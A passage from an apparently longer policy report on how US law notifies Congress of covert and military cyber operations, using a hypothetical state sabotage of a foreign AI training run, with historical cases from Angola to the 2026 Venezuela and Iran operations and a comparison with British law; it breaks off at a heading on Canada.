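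Public policy has moved toward more frequent cyberattacks. President Trump released a national cyber strategy on March 6, 2026. The Strategist's *Washington's 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* argues that it makes such operations a routine tool of statecraft, and that earlier administrations were already moving in this direction. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. Sutton's office has been drafting a separate strategy for the Pentagon. In early September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a document emphasizing offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry.

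Sutton has also described the purpose of military hacking more broadly than the Pentagon's general counsel did in 2020, when he emphasized countering an adversary's own cyber operations. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) quotes Sutton telling a conference that cyber operations are "not just to counter other malicious cyber actors" and that leaders could also use them "below the level of armed conflict", before turning to physical force. Sabotaging a training run fits this description much better than the older one. But a speech cannot expand the authority under section 394, so lawyers would still have to show that the operation defends the United States or its allies.

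Congress has protected Cyber Command's powers while examining how cyber operations are organized and commanded. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists the act's ban on spending to modify the authorities of Cyber Command's commander. The act also requires exercises to compare ways of commanding cyber operations. For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would order an independent review of whether the command is organized and resourced for its "expanding authorities".

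That bill would also let contractors use their own equipment to gain and maintain access to foreign networks, under the commander's authority and the direct oversight of cleared Pentagon staff. In the example case, a company might gain access to the developer's network for soldiers to use. The pilot covers only access, so the company could not carry out the sabotage itself.

President Trump's August 2026 program is not an alternative because it excludes even hackers who work for foreign states, according to *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026).

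### The 48-hour notice

Congress has required prompt notice of some military cyber operations since 2017. Under *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* (10 U.S.C. § 395), the Secretary of Defense must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. Congress rewrote the definition of "sensitive" in January 2021.

For an operation to qualify, the armed forces must carry it out, and they must intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organization or a country. The United States must not be in publicly acknowledged hostilities with the target. Officials must also have determined that at least one of these is medium or high:

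- the estimate of collateral effects, meaning harm to people or systems other than the target;
- the intelligence that the United States would gain or lose;
- the probability of political retaliation;
- the probability of detection, if the operation is supposed to stay hidden;
- the collateral effects that actually result.

The Secretary can also choose to treat an operation as sensitive even when every estimate is low. Both offensive and defensive operations count, so the Pentagon cannot avoid the notice by describing the sabotage as defense.

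Section 395 might not cover the example case, because it requires the target to be "a country" and the developer is a company. The text mentions a country's armed forces and proxy forces but not its businesses. A lawyer could argue that degrading one company's model is not an attack on a country, in which case even the Secretary's power to treat an operation as sensitive would not bring it under section 395. But to justify military action at all, officials would have to explain how the developer's work threatens the United States, and the most likely explanation is that a foreign state will use the model. After giving that explanation, they could hardly deny that they were acting against that state.

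The deadline is also open to interpretation, because the 48 hours begin "following such operation". If Cyber Command crashed the run on day 31, the notice would be due on day 33. But if it interfered a little each day until the run ended on day 120, lawyers could argue that the operation ended that day and that the notice was not due until day 122. The word "promptly" in the same sentence counts against such a delay, since Congress evidently wanted to learn of sensitive operations quickly.

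Covert actions are exempt from section 395. The exemption makes some sense, since the intelligence committees should already have received a finding, but it can leave both sets of committees uncertain. Defense committees that receive no notice cannot tell whether the operation was a covert action, whether the Pentagon rated its risks as low, or whether it took place at all.

### Who makes the estimates

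Section 395 leaves most of these judgments to the people who plan the operation. The probability of retaliation comes from the political and military assessment in the concept of operations. Congress did not define "medium" or specify who makes the other estimates.

To persuade the Secretary to approve the attack, the planners need to show that the developer will probably not notice, that its government will probably not retaliate and that bystanders will be safe. The same conclusions would remove the duty to notify Congress within 48 hours. The planners therefore have an incentive to rate the risks as low, and even honest planners may do so, because people who have spent weeks designing an operation tend to believe it will work.

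An independent reviewer would find it hard to rate every risk in the example case as low. Other customers may depend on the rented machines, so the sabotage could cause collateral damage. If the model stops improving, the developer's engineers will look for the cause, and once they find it the NSA may lose the access it has used since day 5. Retaliation is also plausible. In the 2026 defense act, Congress ordered the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, which suggests legislators already consider American developers exposed to similar attacks.

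Actual damage can also make an operation sensitive. If the attack shut down a hospital's records in the friendly country, the Pentagon would have to notify Congress even if planners had expected no collateral effects. Section 395 sets no separate deadline for damage discovered a week later.

The Secretary also writes the procedures for complying with section 395 and must give the committees 14 days' notice before changing them. Members could use that time to ask who signs the estimates and whether anyone outside the planning team checks them. If an operation leaks, the Secretary must ensure "to the maximum extent practicable" that the committees hear of it immediately, and must follow any spoken notice with a written one within 48 hours.

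### Cyber weapons and quarterly briefings

An operation that is not "sensitive" may still require notice because of the tool it uses. Under section 396 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary must notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after the armed forces use a cyber weapon that a military department has approved as lawful under international law. This rule applies at any level of risk, and the target need not be a country. The deadline is also harder to delay because the 48 hours start when the weapon is used rather than when the operation ends.

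The weak point of the notice requirement is that it covers only weapons. A program that destroys equipment would probably count, but one that slightly corrupts a developer's data might not. Section 396 also does not require the Secretary to report a program's use unless the Army, Navy or Air Force has reviewed it as a weapon.

Every quarter the Secretary must also send the committees the combined results of these legal reviews. Members might learn from them that the Pentagon has approved a new kind of weapon, but not where it plans to use it. Covert actions are exempt from the notices in section 396, as they are from those in section 395.

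The quarterly briefing is the broadest reporting duty. Section 394 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to brief the defense committees on "any" military cyber operation of the previous quarter, including clandestine ones. The briefing would come too late for an attack early in a quarter, but if day 30 of the example case fell in the last week of a quarter, members could hear about the sabotage while the run still had months to go. Section 394 does not specify how much detail the briefing must give on each operation, so a busy command could cover the sabotage in one sentence.

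### Open strikes and the War Powers Resolution

If the United States bombed a data center and admitted it, the cyber notices would not apply. Instead, the War Powers Resolution would require the President to report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours. The same duty applies when hostilities are imminent, or when the President sends forces into foreign territory "equipped for combat". The report must explain the circumstances, the legal authority for the action and its likely scope and duration.

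The 60-day limit is narrower and does not apply when forces merely enter foreign territory equipped for combat. It would also do little to restrain a strike on a data center, which might be over in one night, but it would matter if the other country retaliated and the fighting continued.

Presidents have read "hostilities" narrowly. Watford lists four factors that executive branch lawyers consider: how limited the mission is, the military means used, the likelihood of American casualties and the risk of escalation. A missile strike on one building is a limited mission with little risk to American troops. But it uses conventional explosives, and if the building belongs to a nuclear-armed rival, the risk of escalation is severe. A President who claimed that such a strike was not hostilities would have a poor case on two of the four factors.

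The President also needs constitutional authority to order a strike without Congress. In April 2011 Caroline Krass, then at the Office of Legal Counsel, wrote an opinion on the air campaign in Libya. She concluded that the President could use force without prior approval from Congress to serve important national interests, as long as the expected nature, scope and duration of the fighting did not amount to "war" in the constitutional sense. That reasoning is harder to apply to a country that could attack American cities in return.

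### Whether a cyberattack can count as hostilities

Congress has not settled whether a cyberattack alone can amount to hostilities. In section 394 it affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct operations in cyberspace "short of hostilities", as the War Powers Resolution uses that term. The phrase suggests that legislators thought some cyber operations might count as hostilities, but they also specified that nothing in the section changes the Resolution.

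The executive branch's factors mostly weigh against treating the sabotage as hostilities. An operator at a keyboard in Maryland is in no immediate danger, and the military means are software. Corrupting a model's data would almost certainly not count as hostilities. An attack that made a power plant explode and killed its workers is a less clear case, since a bomb could have had the same effect. Even then, a lawyer applying these factors would have to rely mainly on the risk of escalation to argue that the attack counted. Brecher's doubt that a cyberattack would ever trigger the Resolution therefore still seems right for the kind of sabotage in the example case.

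Cyberattacks may increasingly accompany physical attacks, which would require a report anyway. President Trump said that a cyberattack caused power outages during the US operation to seize Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, although experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks could explain the outages.

Section 395 also uses the Resolution's definition of hostilities, which limits what a President can argue. Suppose the United States bombed one data center and then spent three months attacking others through their networks. To avoid the 60-day limit, the President could deny that this was hostilities, but the sensitive cyberattacks would still require 48-hour notices. If the President publicly acknowledged hostilities, the notices would no longer be required, but the 60-day limit would apply.

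### The example case by the military route

On day 20, analysts judge the run dangerous, and Cyber Command begins to plan an attack. Its lawyers have to decide whether section 394 applies, which is uncertain. By day 30, the President has received a concept of operations that estimates each risk and has approved it orally. The attack begins on day 31.

If the planners rated any of the listed risks medium or high, the defense committees should receive a written notice by day 33, unless lawyers count the deadline from the end of the operation. If the planners rated every risk low and the tool was not a reviewed weapon, the committees would not be told until the quarterly briefing. The intelligence committees would receive no notice of the sabotage under these rules, though they should already know about the NSA's intelligence collection.

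The table compares the military route with the covert action route, assuming the President gives full notice of the finding and the Pentagon treats the military operation as sensitive.

| Test | Covert action with a finding | Military operation under section 394 |
|---|---|---|
| Who outside the executive is told? | 44 members of the intelligence committees | The four defense committees, with more than 150 members |
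| Are they told in time? | Yes, before the sabotage starts, though perhaps only by hours | Within 48 hours after it; in time only if the damage builds up slowly |
| Can they stop or change it? | No veto; they can object beforehand and later cut off funds | No veto; they can object once it has begun and later cut off funds |
| Does anyone answer for it afterwards? | The President signed a finding, which the committee chairmen hold | The chain of command, but Congress need not receive any document signed by the President |

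Supporters of the military route can point to its faster approval, since nobody has to draft a finding or have a group of lawyers from several departments review it. The attack itself may still be delayed. Sutton said in September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply", so a team trained for this work might have to drop another mission first.

A military chain of command also helps anyone who investigates later. Orders pass between identifiable officers who are subject to military law. The concept of operations records what the planners expected, which an investigator can compare with what happened. The military reviews its weapons under international law, whereas the CIA's lawyers promise to comply with that law only "to the extent possible" in covert action.

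The defense committees are notified late, but they are still well placed to restrict further sabotage. The armed services committees write a defense bill every year, and the appropriations committees control the Pentagon's money. Both receive the notice directly, so unlike Gang of Eight members, members who wanted to forbid further sabotage would not first have to reveal a secret to the colleagues who write the budget. However, each committee sets its own rules for protecting the notice, and a chairman could limit it to a few members and staff.

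Critics can reply that the military route requires no finding, which is the step that makes a President take responsibility. Without one, the President need not determine that the sabotage is necessary, name its foreign policy objective or plan for what to do if it is exposed. The ban on covert actions intended to influence American politics does not apply either, because the operation is not legally a covert action. If the sabotage went wrong, the President could say the Pentagon had acted under a general delegation, and Congress might have no document showing otherwise.

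Late notice does the most harm when an attack is sudden. If Cyber Command wiped out the run's data in an hour on day 31, a senator who read the notice on day 33 could not save the friendly country's company from the damage. If Cyber Command instead degraded the model gradually, the same senator would have 87 days to press the Secretary to stop the operation or leave the rented machines alone. A Gang of Eight member would have heard on day 30 but could have discussed it with only seven colleagues.

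The Secretary could remove much of this objection by briefing the defense committees before the attack. Section 395 sets a deadline for notice but does not prohibit earlier notice.

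## What oversight has achieved in past operations

Congress wrote most of today's covert action rules after learning, often from the press, of operations it had not known about or had barely noticed. Each of these oversight failures led to a fairly specific rule. Legislators have also stopped or changed some operations in progress, but usually too slowly to have affected an operation against a 120-day training run.

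### The first reporting law and the Church Committee

Until 1974 no statute required the President to approve a covert action or tell Congress about it. CIA directors spoke informally to a few senior legislators, some of whom preferred not to hear the details. The arrangement suited Presidents because they could deny knowledge of anything that went wrong.

Newspapers then revealed that the CIA had worked secretly against Chile's elected government. Cumming also points to revelations about covert military operations in Southeast Asia. Congress responded in December 1974 with the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the President found the operation important to national security and described it to the six appropriate congressional committees.

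In 1975 a temporary Senate committee under Frank Church began investigating the intelligence agencies. It examined CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro, but could not determine whether Presidents had authorized them. Officials had discussed the plots in such vague language that witnesses disagreed about what anyone had approved. Hughes-Ryan was already law, but the committee's work showed why a President's personal approval should be on record.

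The investigation also led to permanent intelligence committees in the Senate in 1976 and the House in 1977. In 1980 Congress replaced Hughes-Ryan and limited covert action reports to these two committees. This left fewer people who could leak a secret, but it also excluded the foreign affairs committees, whose members were better placed to ask whether an operation made sense as foreign policy.

### Angola and the first funding ban

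In July 1975 President Ford approved secret aid to two factions in Angola's civil war. The CIA briefed members of Congress as Hughes-Ryan required. Senator Dick Clark, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on Africa, visited the region that August and came back doubting what the agency had told him. He could not argue his case in public because the operation was secret.

That autumn and winter, press reports started the debate. Congress banned the aid in a defense spending bill, which Ford signed in February 1976. Clark then sponsored a longer-lasting ban, which Congress repealed in 1985.

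Angola is probably the clearest case of Congress stopping a covert action, and the ban came nearly seven months after Ford approved the operation. At the same pace, a ban in the example case would come around day 235, almost four months after the training run ended. Congress also needed the leaks, because Clark had known enough to object since the summer but could not win a vote while most of his colleagues knew nothing about the operation.

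Congress took a milder approach when the CIA was again arming Angolan rebels under President George H. W. Bush. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, by a former staff director of the House subcommittee on Africa, describes how two dissenting members of the House Intelligence Committee helped write conditions on the aid. Under these conditions, the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop supplying weapons as Angola moved toward free elections. A senior US official later acknowledged that the conditions "had a positive effect on both sides" of the war.

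### The mining of Nicaragua's harbors

In 1981 President Reagan approved covert support for the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Newspapers soon reported details of the program. Edward Boland, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, then supported a law against spending money to overthrow that government. According to Just Security, he later arranged a secret session of the House so that every member could learn about the program before debating stricter limits.

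In early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbors, and the mines damaged ships from several countries, including a Soviet tanker. William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, had mentioned the mining to the Senate Intelligence Committee in one sentence of a long briefing, and most members missed it. Barry Goldwater, the committee's conservative Republican chairman, publicly denounced Casey for withholding information. The Senate voted 84 to 12 to condemn the mining.

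Casey could say that he had told the committee, so he and its leaders signed an agreement, the Casey Accords, on how the CIA would report future covert actions. Cumming writes that the 1991 law codified parts of this agreement. Senators had known about the Contra program but had not understood that it now included mines. The present duty to report significant new steps under an old finding addresses the same problem.

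The CIA aimed the mining at Nicaragua's economy but hit other countries' ships. An attack on the developer in the example case could likewise harm other customers of the company that rents out the machines. If an official mentioned those machines in one sentence of a two-hour briefing, a busy senator could easily miss the main danger.

In October 1984 Congress banned US intelligence agencies from supporting the Contras, nearly three years after Reagan approved that support. The ban stopped the CIA's open-ended funding, but not the war or the White House's part in it. Reagan accepted the law, but members of his National Security Council staff evaded it by raising money from foreign governments and private donors. Congress approved new aid in 1986.

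### The Iran arms sales

In 1985 the Reagan administration let Israel ship American missiles to Iran, hoping that Iran would help free American hostages in Lebanon. That November the CIA helped with a shipment before the President had signed any finding. In December Reagan signed one meant to approve what the agency had already done. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the finding.

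Reagan signed another finding on Iran on January 17, 1986, which authorized secret missile transfers and told Casey not to inform Congress. Some months later, Casey and the Senate committee's leaders added a promise to their accords that the CIA would give notice before supplying significant military equipment for the first time in an operation already under way. The Iran finding was already in force, as Cumming notes, and Casey was hiding a weapons delivery from the senators when he made the promise.

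A Lebanese magazine exposed the arms sales to Iran in November 1986, more than nine months after the January finding. It then emerged that NSC staff had used some of the profits to help the Contras. Committee members had asked the White House about its dealings with the Contras in 1985 and 1986 and had accepted false denials. Just Security counts this among the committees' worst failures.

Congress wrote several parts of the 1991 law in response to the Iran-Contra affair. It banned retroactive findings because of the one Poindexter destroyed, and the law's negotiators demanded notice "within a few days" because Congress had gone months without being told. Congress also made the law cover every agency and every source of money, because the NSC staff had used donations and arms profits.

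Officials answered for the Iran-Contra affair, though incompletely. Congress held televised hearings in 1987, and a special prosecutor won convictions against several officials. Appeals courts overturned two of the most important convictions, those of Poindexter and his aide Oliver North. In 1992 President Bush pardoned six other people, including a former defense secretary whose trial had not begun.

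### The CIA program disclosed in 2009

In June 2009 Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, learned of a secret program the agency had begun after the September 11 attacks. He canceled it and told both intelligence committees the next day. Press reports described it as a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and said Vice President Cheney had told the CIA not to inform Congress.

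The program had apparently never carried out a mission. Its defenders argued that the CIA had no duty to report a plan that might never be used, and that an earlier finding already covered attacks on al-Qaeda. Democrats on the House committee replied that the agency had concealed significant activity for almost eight years.

The disclosure came while Congress was already arguing over restricted briefings about interrogation and surveillance, so it was not the only cause of the changes made in 2010. Those changes included six questions about new steps under an old finding. One is whether a step requires broader authority, including authority for "research, development, or operations", as the Congressional Research Service notes. A similar program would therefore be harder to leave out of a report today, if someone at the CIA recognized it as new.

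Congress heard about the 2009 program only because a new director decided to mention it. An agency could likewise spend years preparing to sabotage an AI project before it considered that it had begun a covert action.

### Objections that stopped or changed a plan

A few committee objections have become public. In 1983 American newspapers reported that the CIA had proposed overthrowing the military government of Suriname, and that the administration dropped the plan after both intelligence committees objected. The members had heard of the plan before the operation began, so they did not need to pass a law or wait for a leak.

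In 1988 the Senate committee objected to a plan to support a coup against Manuel Noriega, Panama's ruler, partly because Noriega might be killed. The administration did not go ahead. When Panamanian officers tried to overthrow him in October 1989 and failed, Bush administration officials complained that the committee's restrictions had kept them from giving more help. The United States invaded Panama that December, and 23 Americans died, according to Just Security. An objection can stop an operation and still turn out badly, though nobody can know whether the 1988 plan would have avoided the invasion.

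*Time* magazine reported in 2004 that Nancy Pelosi, then a Gang of Eight member, had strongly opposed a plan to help favored candidates in Iraq's coming election, and that the White House scaled it back. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported that officials had pursued much the same aim outside the normal channels. If Hersh was right, Pelosi's objection mainly changed who did the work. A legislator who persuades the President to drop a plan to sabotage a training run might also struggle to find out whether officials had adopted another.

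The committees have also let many programs pass with little challenge. Just Security quotes the scholar Loch Johnson's judgment that "cheerleaders" for the agencies have outnumbered champions of accountability. It also criticizes the committees for failing to test the Obama administration's overconfident assumptions about Syria's rebels. In the example case, the committees would repeat this failure if they accepted the day 20 forecast about the model without asking who had checked it.

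### Faulty technology for the Soviet Union

The closest historical parallel to sabotaging an AI project dates from the early 1980s. A KGB officer gave French intelligence a large collection of documents on the Soviet effort to steal Western technology, and France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, a White House official, proposed letting Soviet agents obtain products that would look genuine and later fail. Weiss wrote in a 1996 article for the CIA's journal that William Casey, the CIA director, liked the idea. The CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried it out with help from American companies.

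Weiss wrote that altered chips reached Soviet military equipment and that flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline. Thomas Reed, another former official, claimed in 2004 that sabotaged software had caused an enormous pipeline explosion in 1982. Former Soviet officials have disputed his account, and no independent evidence has confirmed it.

Neither a finding for the operation nor any notice to Congress appears to be public. The government may have followed the rules and kept the documents secret. Or officials may have decided that the rules did not apply, because tricking another country's spies can be described as counterintelligence. On this view, the Soviet Union damaged itself by stealing goods it had no right to.

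The argument would be weaker if US operatives entered an AI developer's network, even if the developer had copied American models, because they would then be attacking its work rather than letting it steal something defective.

Stuxnet provides little more evidence about whether legislators were notified. The US government has never officially acknowledged its role in the operation, so there is no official public account of which legislators knew.

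### Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, US forces began attacking boats that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs from Venezuela. On October 15, President Trump confirmed that he had authorized CIA action in Venezuela, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (2025). BBC's *How CIA deployment gives Trump no 'limitations' on Venezuela action* calls the admission highly unusual. Because Trump had not acknowledged any particular operation, the CIA could still hide what it did under the authorization.

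The public announcement did not bring Congress better information. Later that month the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, wrote that they had received "virtually no information" on how spy agencies were supporting the boat strikes. They called this a clear violation of the duty to keep the committees informed, according to the Daily Herald's *Top Democrats demand details of spy agencies' role in boat strikes*. The administration then explained its legal case to a group of Republican senators at a classified briefing that excluded Democrats, according to Roll Call's *Warner demands intel sharing after secret GOP Venezuela briefing* (2025).

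Review inside the executive branch had also weakened. Earlier in 2025, government lawyers had questioned the legal basis for military strikes on cartels and delayed action, according to the Daily Herald article. By October, the NSC's whole legal team of about half a dozen people had left and had not been replaced.

In December the CIA used a drone to attack a Venezuelan dock. Trump mentioned the attack in a radio interview within days but would not say whether the CIA or the military had carried it out. Associated Press' *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025) suggests that he may have chosen the CIA because he expected Congress to scrutinize it less than a military strike. No public account identifies which members of Congress, if any, received notice beforehand.

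On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. A spokesperson for Senator Chuck Schumer told Semafor that the Gang of Eight had received no advance notice. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the raid was a "trigger-based mission" that did not allow for advance notice, according to Scripps News. Trump cited the risk of leaks, PolitiFact reports.

Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, defended the decision not to tell Congress about the Venezuela raid beforehand. In comments quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Schumer presses Republicans critical of Venezuela attack*, he compared the raid to an FBI arrest, which nobody announces to Congress. But he also said that the forces had waited four days for the right weather. Officials therefore had time to call eight members of Congress, and their real reason for not doing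 so was secrecy.

The raid was an acknowledged military operation, so covert action law did not require a finding or notice to the Gang of Eight. The administration broke with a custom, which legislators have little power to enforce. Several legislators made a more serious complaint about what the administration had told Congress. Himes (2026) said that Rubio had repeatedly told Congress the administration did not intend to force a change of government. After the raid, Rubio told reporters that officials had planned it for months (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a letter released by the Office of Senator Bennet (2026), senators suggested that some agencies had failed in their legal duty to keep Congress informed while planning for regime change.

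On January 8 the Senate voted to advance a resolution to remove US forces from hostilities in Venezuela, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (2026). Trump pressured the Republicans who had supported it, and the next week the Senate dismissed the resolution 51 to 50, according to KSL's *Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers*. Republican leaders argued that the resolution no longer qualified for a guaranteed vote because there were no ongoing hostilities, NOTUS reports. The same argument would defeat an attempt to halt an act of sabotage that took an hour, because the sabotage would be over before the Senate could vote.

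### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Republican leaders in both chambers knew beforehand, but some key Democrats heard only afterward, according to Ferris and Rimmer's *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*. CNN corrected the story to clarify that Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had received a call before the strikes.

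Congressional leaders had more warning before the war that began on February 28, 2026. Rubio briefed the Gang of Eight for an hour on the Tuesday before. He called them again just before the attack and reached seven (Gringlas, 2026, *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*). The armed services committees heard after the strikes had started. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) cites a report that Himes was the member Rubio didn't reach, but sources told Semafor that Himes did get a warning.

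Himes had already objected at the briefing, where, according to his later statement, he told Rubio that military action in the region "almost never ends well" for the United States (Himes, 2026). The administration had told a senior opponent early enough for him to argue against the action, but his argument had no effect.

In June the House and Senate both passed a resolution directing Trump to end the Iran war, the first time both chambers had done so since the War Powers Resolution of 1973. The White House said the resolution had no legal force because it did not go to the President for signature (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). The next day the Senate rejected a version that would have been binding.

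US forces attacked Iran again on July 7. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that Trump's formal notice to Congress was dated July 10, although the law requires notice within 48 hours. Later that month the House passed another resolution to halt the military action and the Senate rejected a similar one, according to the Associated Press's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports that the Senate rejected another on November 19, by 51 to 48.

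Voters had meanwhile given Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. Curlee (2026) notes in *After Good Faith* that nearly three in four voters called the war a major factor in their choice. Voters could hold the President accountable in this way only because the war was public, so they could not do the same for sabotage that looks like a foreign company's bad luck.

Democrats are also preparing to investigate the administration's handling of the spy agencies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, Himes told Reuters there was evidence that analysts were "hesitant to write on topics that they think might be controversial". If so, an analyst who doubted on day 20 that the foreign model was dangerous might not write that down, and a later investigator would find no sign of disagreement.

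### Why courts rarely decide these disputes

Judges have settled few of these arguments. To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. Someone unaware of a secret operation cannot show that it injured them, and the Supreme Court has made it hard for individual legislators to sue over Congress's lost powers. Even with the Iran resolution, which both chambers had passed in public, the legal scholar Scott Anderson told Zengerle it was "not clear who might have standing to sue".

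Courts also leave some decisions about war and foreign policy to the President and Congress, under the political question doctrine. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials linked to chemical weapons and al-Qaeda. The owner denied any link and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case because deciding it would have required judging whether the President had been right to attack. The company that owns the rented machines in the example case could expect a similar ruling if it sued.

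A plaintiff who got past these obstacles would still need evidence. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security, and judges sometimes dismiss a case that cannot continue without that information. Nicaraguans and members of Congress sued over aid to the Contras, and an appeals court dismissed the suit in 1985 on several different grounds.

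The courts have still influenced oversight indirectly. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot take legally binding action without presenting it to the President, so the White House could dismiss the June 2026 resolution. In 2015 the Court declined to read its *Curtiss-Wright* decision as giving the President unbounded power over foreign affairs. That weakens the main precedent behind the 1986 opinion on delaying notice, though no court has ruled on the opinion itself.

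Criminal trials are the main exception. The Iran-Contra prosecutor could charge officials with lying to Congress and destroying documents, which are ordinary crimes whether or not selling missiles was bad policy. An official who gave a committee false information about a sabotaged training run could face similar charges, but the prosecutor would work for the same administration as the official unless someone appointed an independent one.

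### The cases on the four tests

The table includes two open military operations, the Maduro raid and the 2026 Iran war, because they show how the same leaders handled notice.

| Case | Who outside the executive knew? | In time? | Did Congress stop or change it? | Did anyone answer for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola aid, 1975–76 | Members of several committees | Yes | Yes, by a funding ban after nearly seven months | Partly, in public debate |
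| Suriname plan, reported 1983 | Both intelligence committees | Yes, before it began | Yes, reportedly dropped | No operation to answer for |
| Soviet technology, 1980s | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No public accounting |
| Nicaragua mining, 1984 | Senate committee, in one sentence | No | Partly; later funding ban, which White House staff evaded | Partly; Casey accepted new reporting rules |
| Iran arms sales, 1985–86 | Nobody in Congress | No | No; the press exposed it | Yes, though pardons and appeals undid much of it |
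| CIA program, 2001–09 | Nobody in Congress for almost eight years | No, though before any known mission | No; the CIA director canceled it | No known penalty |
| CIA action in Venezuela, from 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | No | Not so far |
| Maduro raid, 2026 | No advance notice | No | No; resolution failed by one vote | Not so far |
| Iran war, 2026 | At least seven of the Gang of Eight | Yes, by days | No; attacks resumed after both chambers objected | Partly, at the midterm elections |

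These nine cases are a poor basis for estimating how often oversight works. Most are known because someone leaked them, they failed or the President announced them. If a committee chairman talked the CIA out of a reckless plan last year, only a small group would know, and the plan would not appear in this table. Unreported operations that no legislator questioned are missing for the same reason.

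The record is thin even for specialists with access to Congress. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service could not establish whether Presidents had generally limited restricted notice to operations sensitive enough to justify it. It also left open whether the Gang of Eight had ever decided to share what it knew with the full committees.

The cases are better evidence about when objections work. Both funding bans came after press coverage, and the faster one took more than twice the 90 days left in the example case. The Suriname and Panama objections worked sooner because committee members heard of the plans while officials could still easily abandon them. A legislator who wanted to stop the sabotage of a training run would therefore have the best chance on day 30, before the sabotage began, and would need an administration willing to listen.

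## How other democracies authorize secret sabotage abroad

An American President can order a covert action even if every legislator who is told about it objects. Other democracies also leave such decisions mostly to the executive branch, but some require a second person or body to agree first. British law requires one minister's signature, while Canadian law requires the signatures of two ministers. Japan normally requires the approval of an independent commission. In November 2026 Germany's parliament voted to let its foreign intelligence service act on threats as well as report them.

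The example case needs only small changes to fit these countries. Suppose a country's own analysts judge the run dangerous on day 20, its head of government wants the sabotage to start on day 30, and some of the developer's staff are citizens of that country. As before, the rented machines are in a friendly third country.

### One minister's signature in the United Kingdom

British law has no category of covert action, but section 7 of the *Intelligence Services Act 1994* lets a Secretary of State authorize acts outside the British Islands. Nobody is liable in the United Kingdom, under criminal or civil law, for an act authorized this way. The Foreign Secretary normally signs, because that minister is responsible for the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) and for GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. An officer caught tampering with rented machines in a friendly country could still go to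 prison there.

Section 7 is broad enough to cover sabotage. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the agencies, wrote in its report for 2017 that a minister may authorize one specific act or a range of activities, including support for covert work overseas. MI6's statutory functions include both gathering information about people abroad and performing "other tasks" relating to their actions or intentions.

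The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for one of the agency's functions and that their nature and likely consequences will be reasonable. American law does not require a President to determine that a covert action's consequences are reasonable. In the example case, the Foreign Secretary would have to consider the other customers who depend on the rented machines. But nobody outside the government reviews the minister's judgment in advance. The authorization lasts six months and can be renewed, so one signed on day 30 would still be in force when the training run ended.

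A hacking warrant is harder to get because, under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner decides within three working days. The commissioner considers whether the hacking is necessary and proportionate, and can refuse approval.

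However, these warrants are for obtaining communications and other information, not for sabotage. A judge might therefore have approved GCHQ's entry into the developer's network to read files on day 5, but would have no say in its plan to ruin the model on day 30. GCHQ does not always need a warrant even to read files if the hacking has no connection with the British Islands.

IPCO inspects section 7 authorizations after ministers have signed them. If its inspectors visited at the right time, they could find this one during the run and criticize it, but they could not cancel it.

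Parliament would probably know nothing about the operation. Its Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses. Under a 2013 law, the committee can examine an operational matter if it and the Prime Minister agree that the matter is of significant national interest and not part of an ongoing operation. Otherwise it needs the Prime Minister's invitation or information that the government volunteers. If GCHQ kept its access to the developer after day 120 for use against the next model, ministers could say the operation was still going on. The Prime Minister can also remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports.

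The committee depends heavily on the government's cooperation. In 2018, for example, it ended its inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question all the officers it wanted to.

The National Cyber Force, which combines staff from the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence, now carries out many British offensive cyber operations. A British reviewer would therefore have to establish whose legal powers the operators had used, which is a version of the American classification problem.

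### Two ministers in Canada

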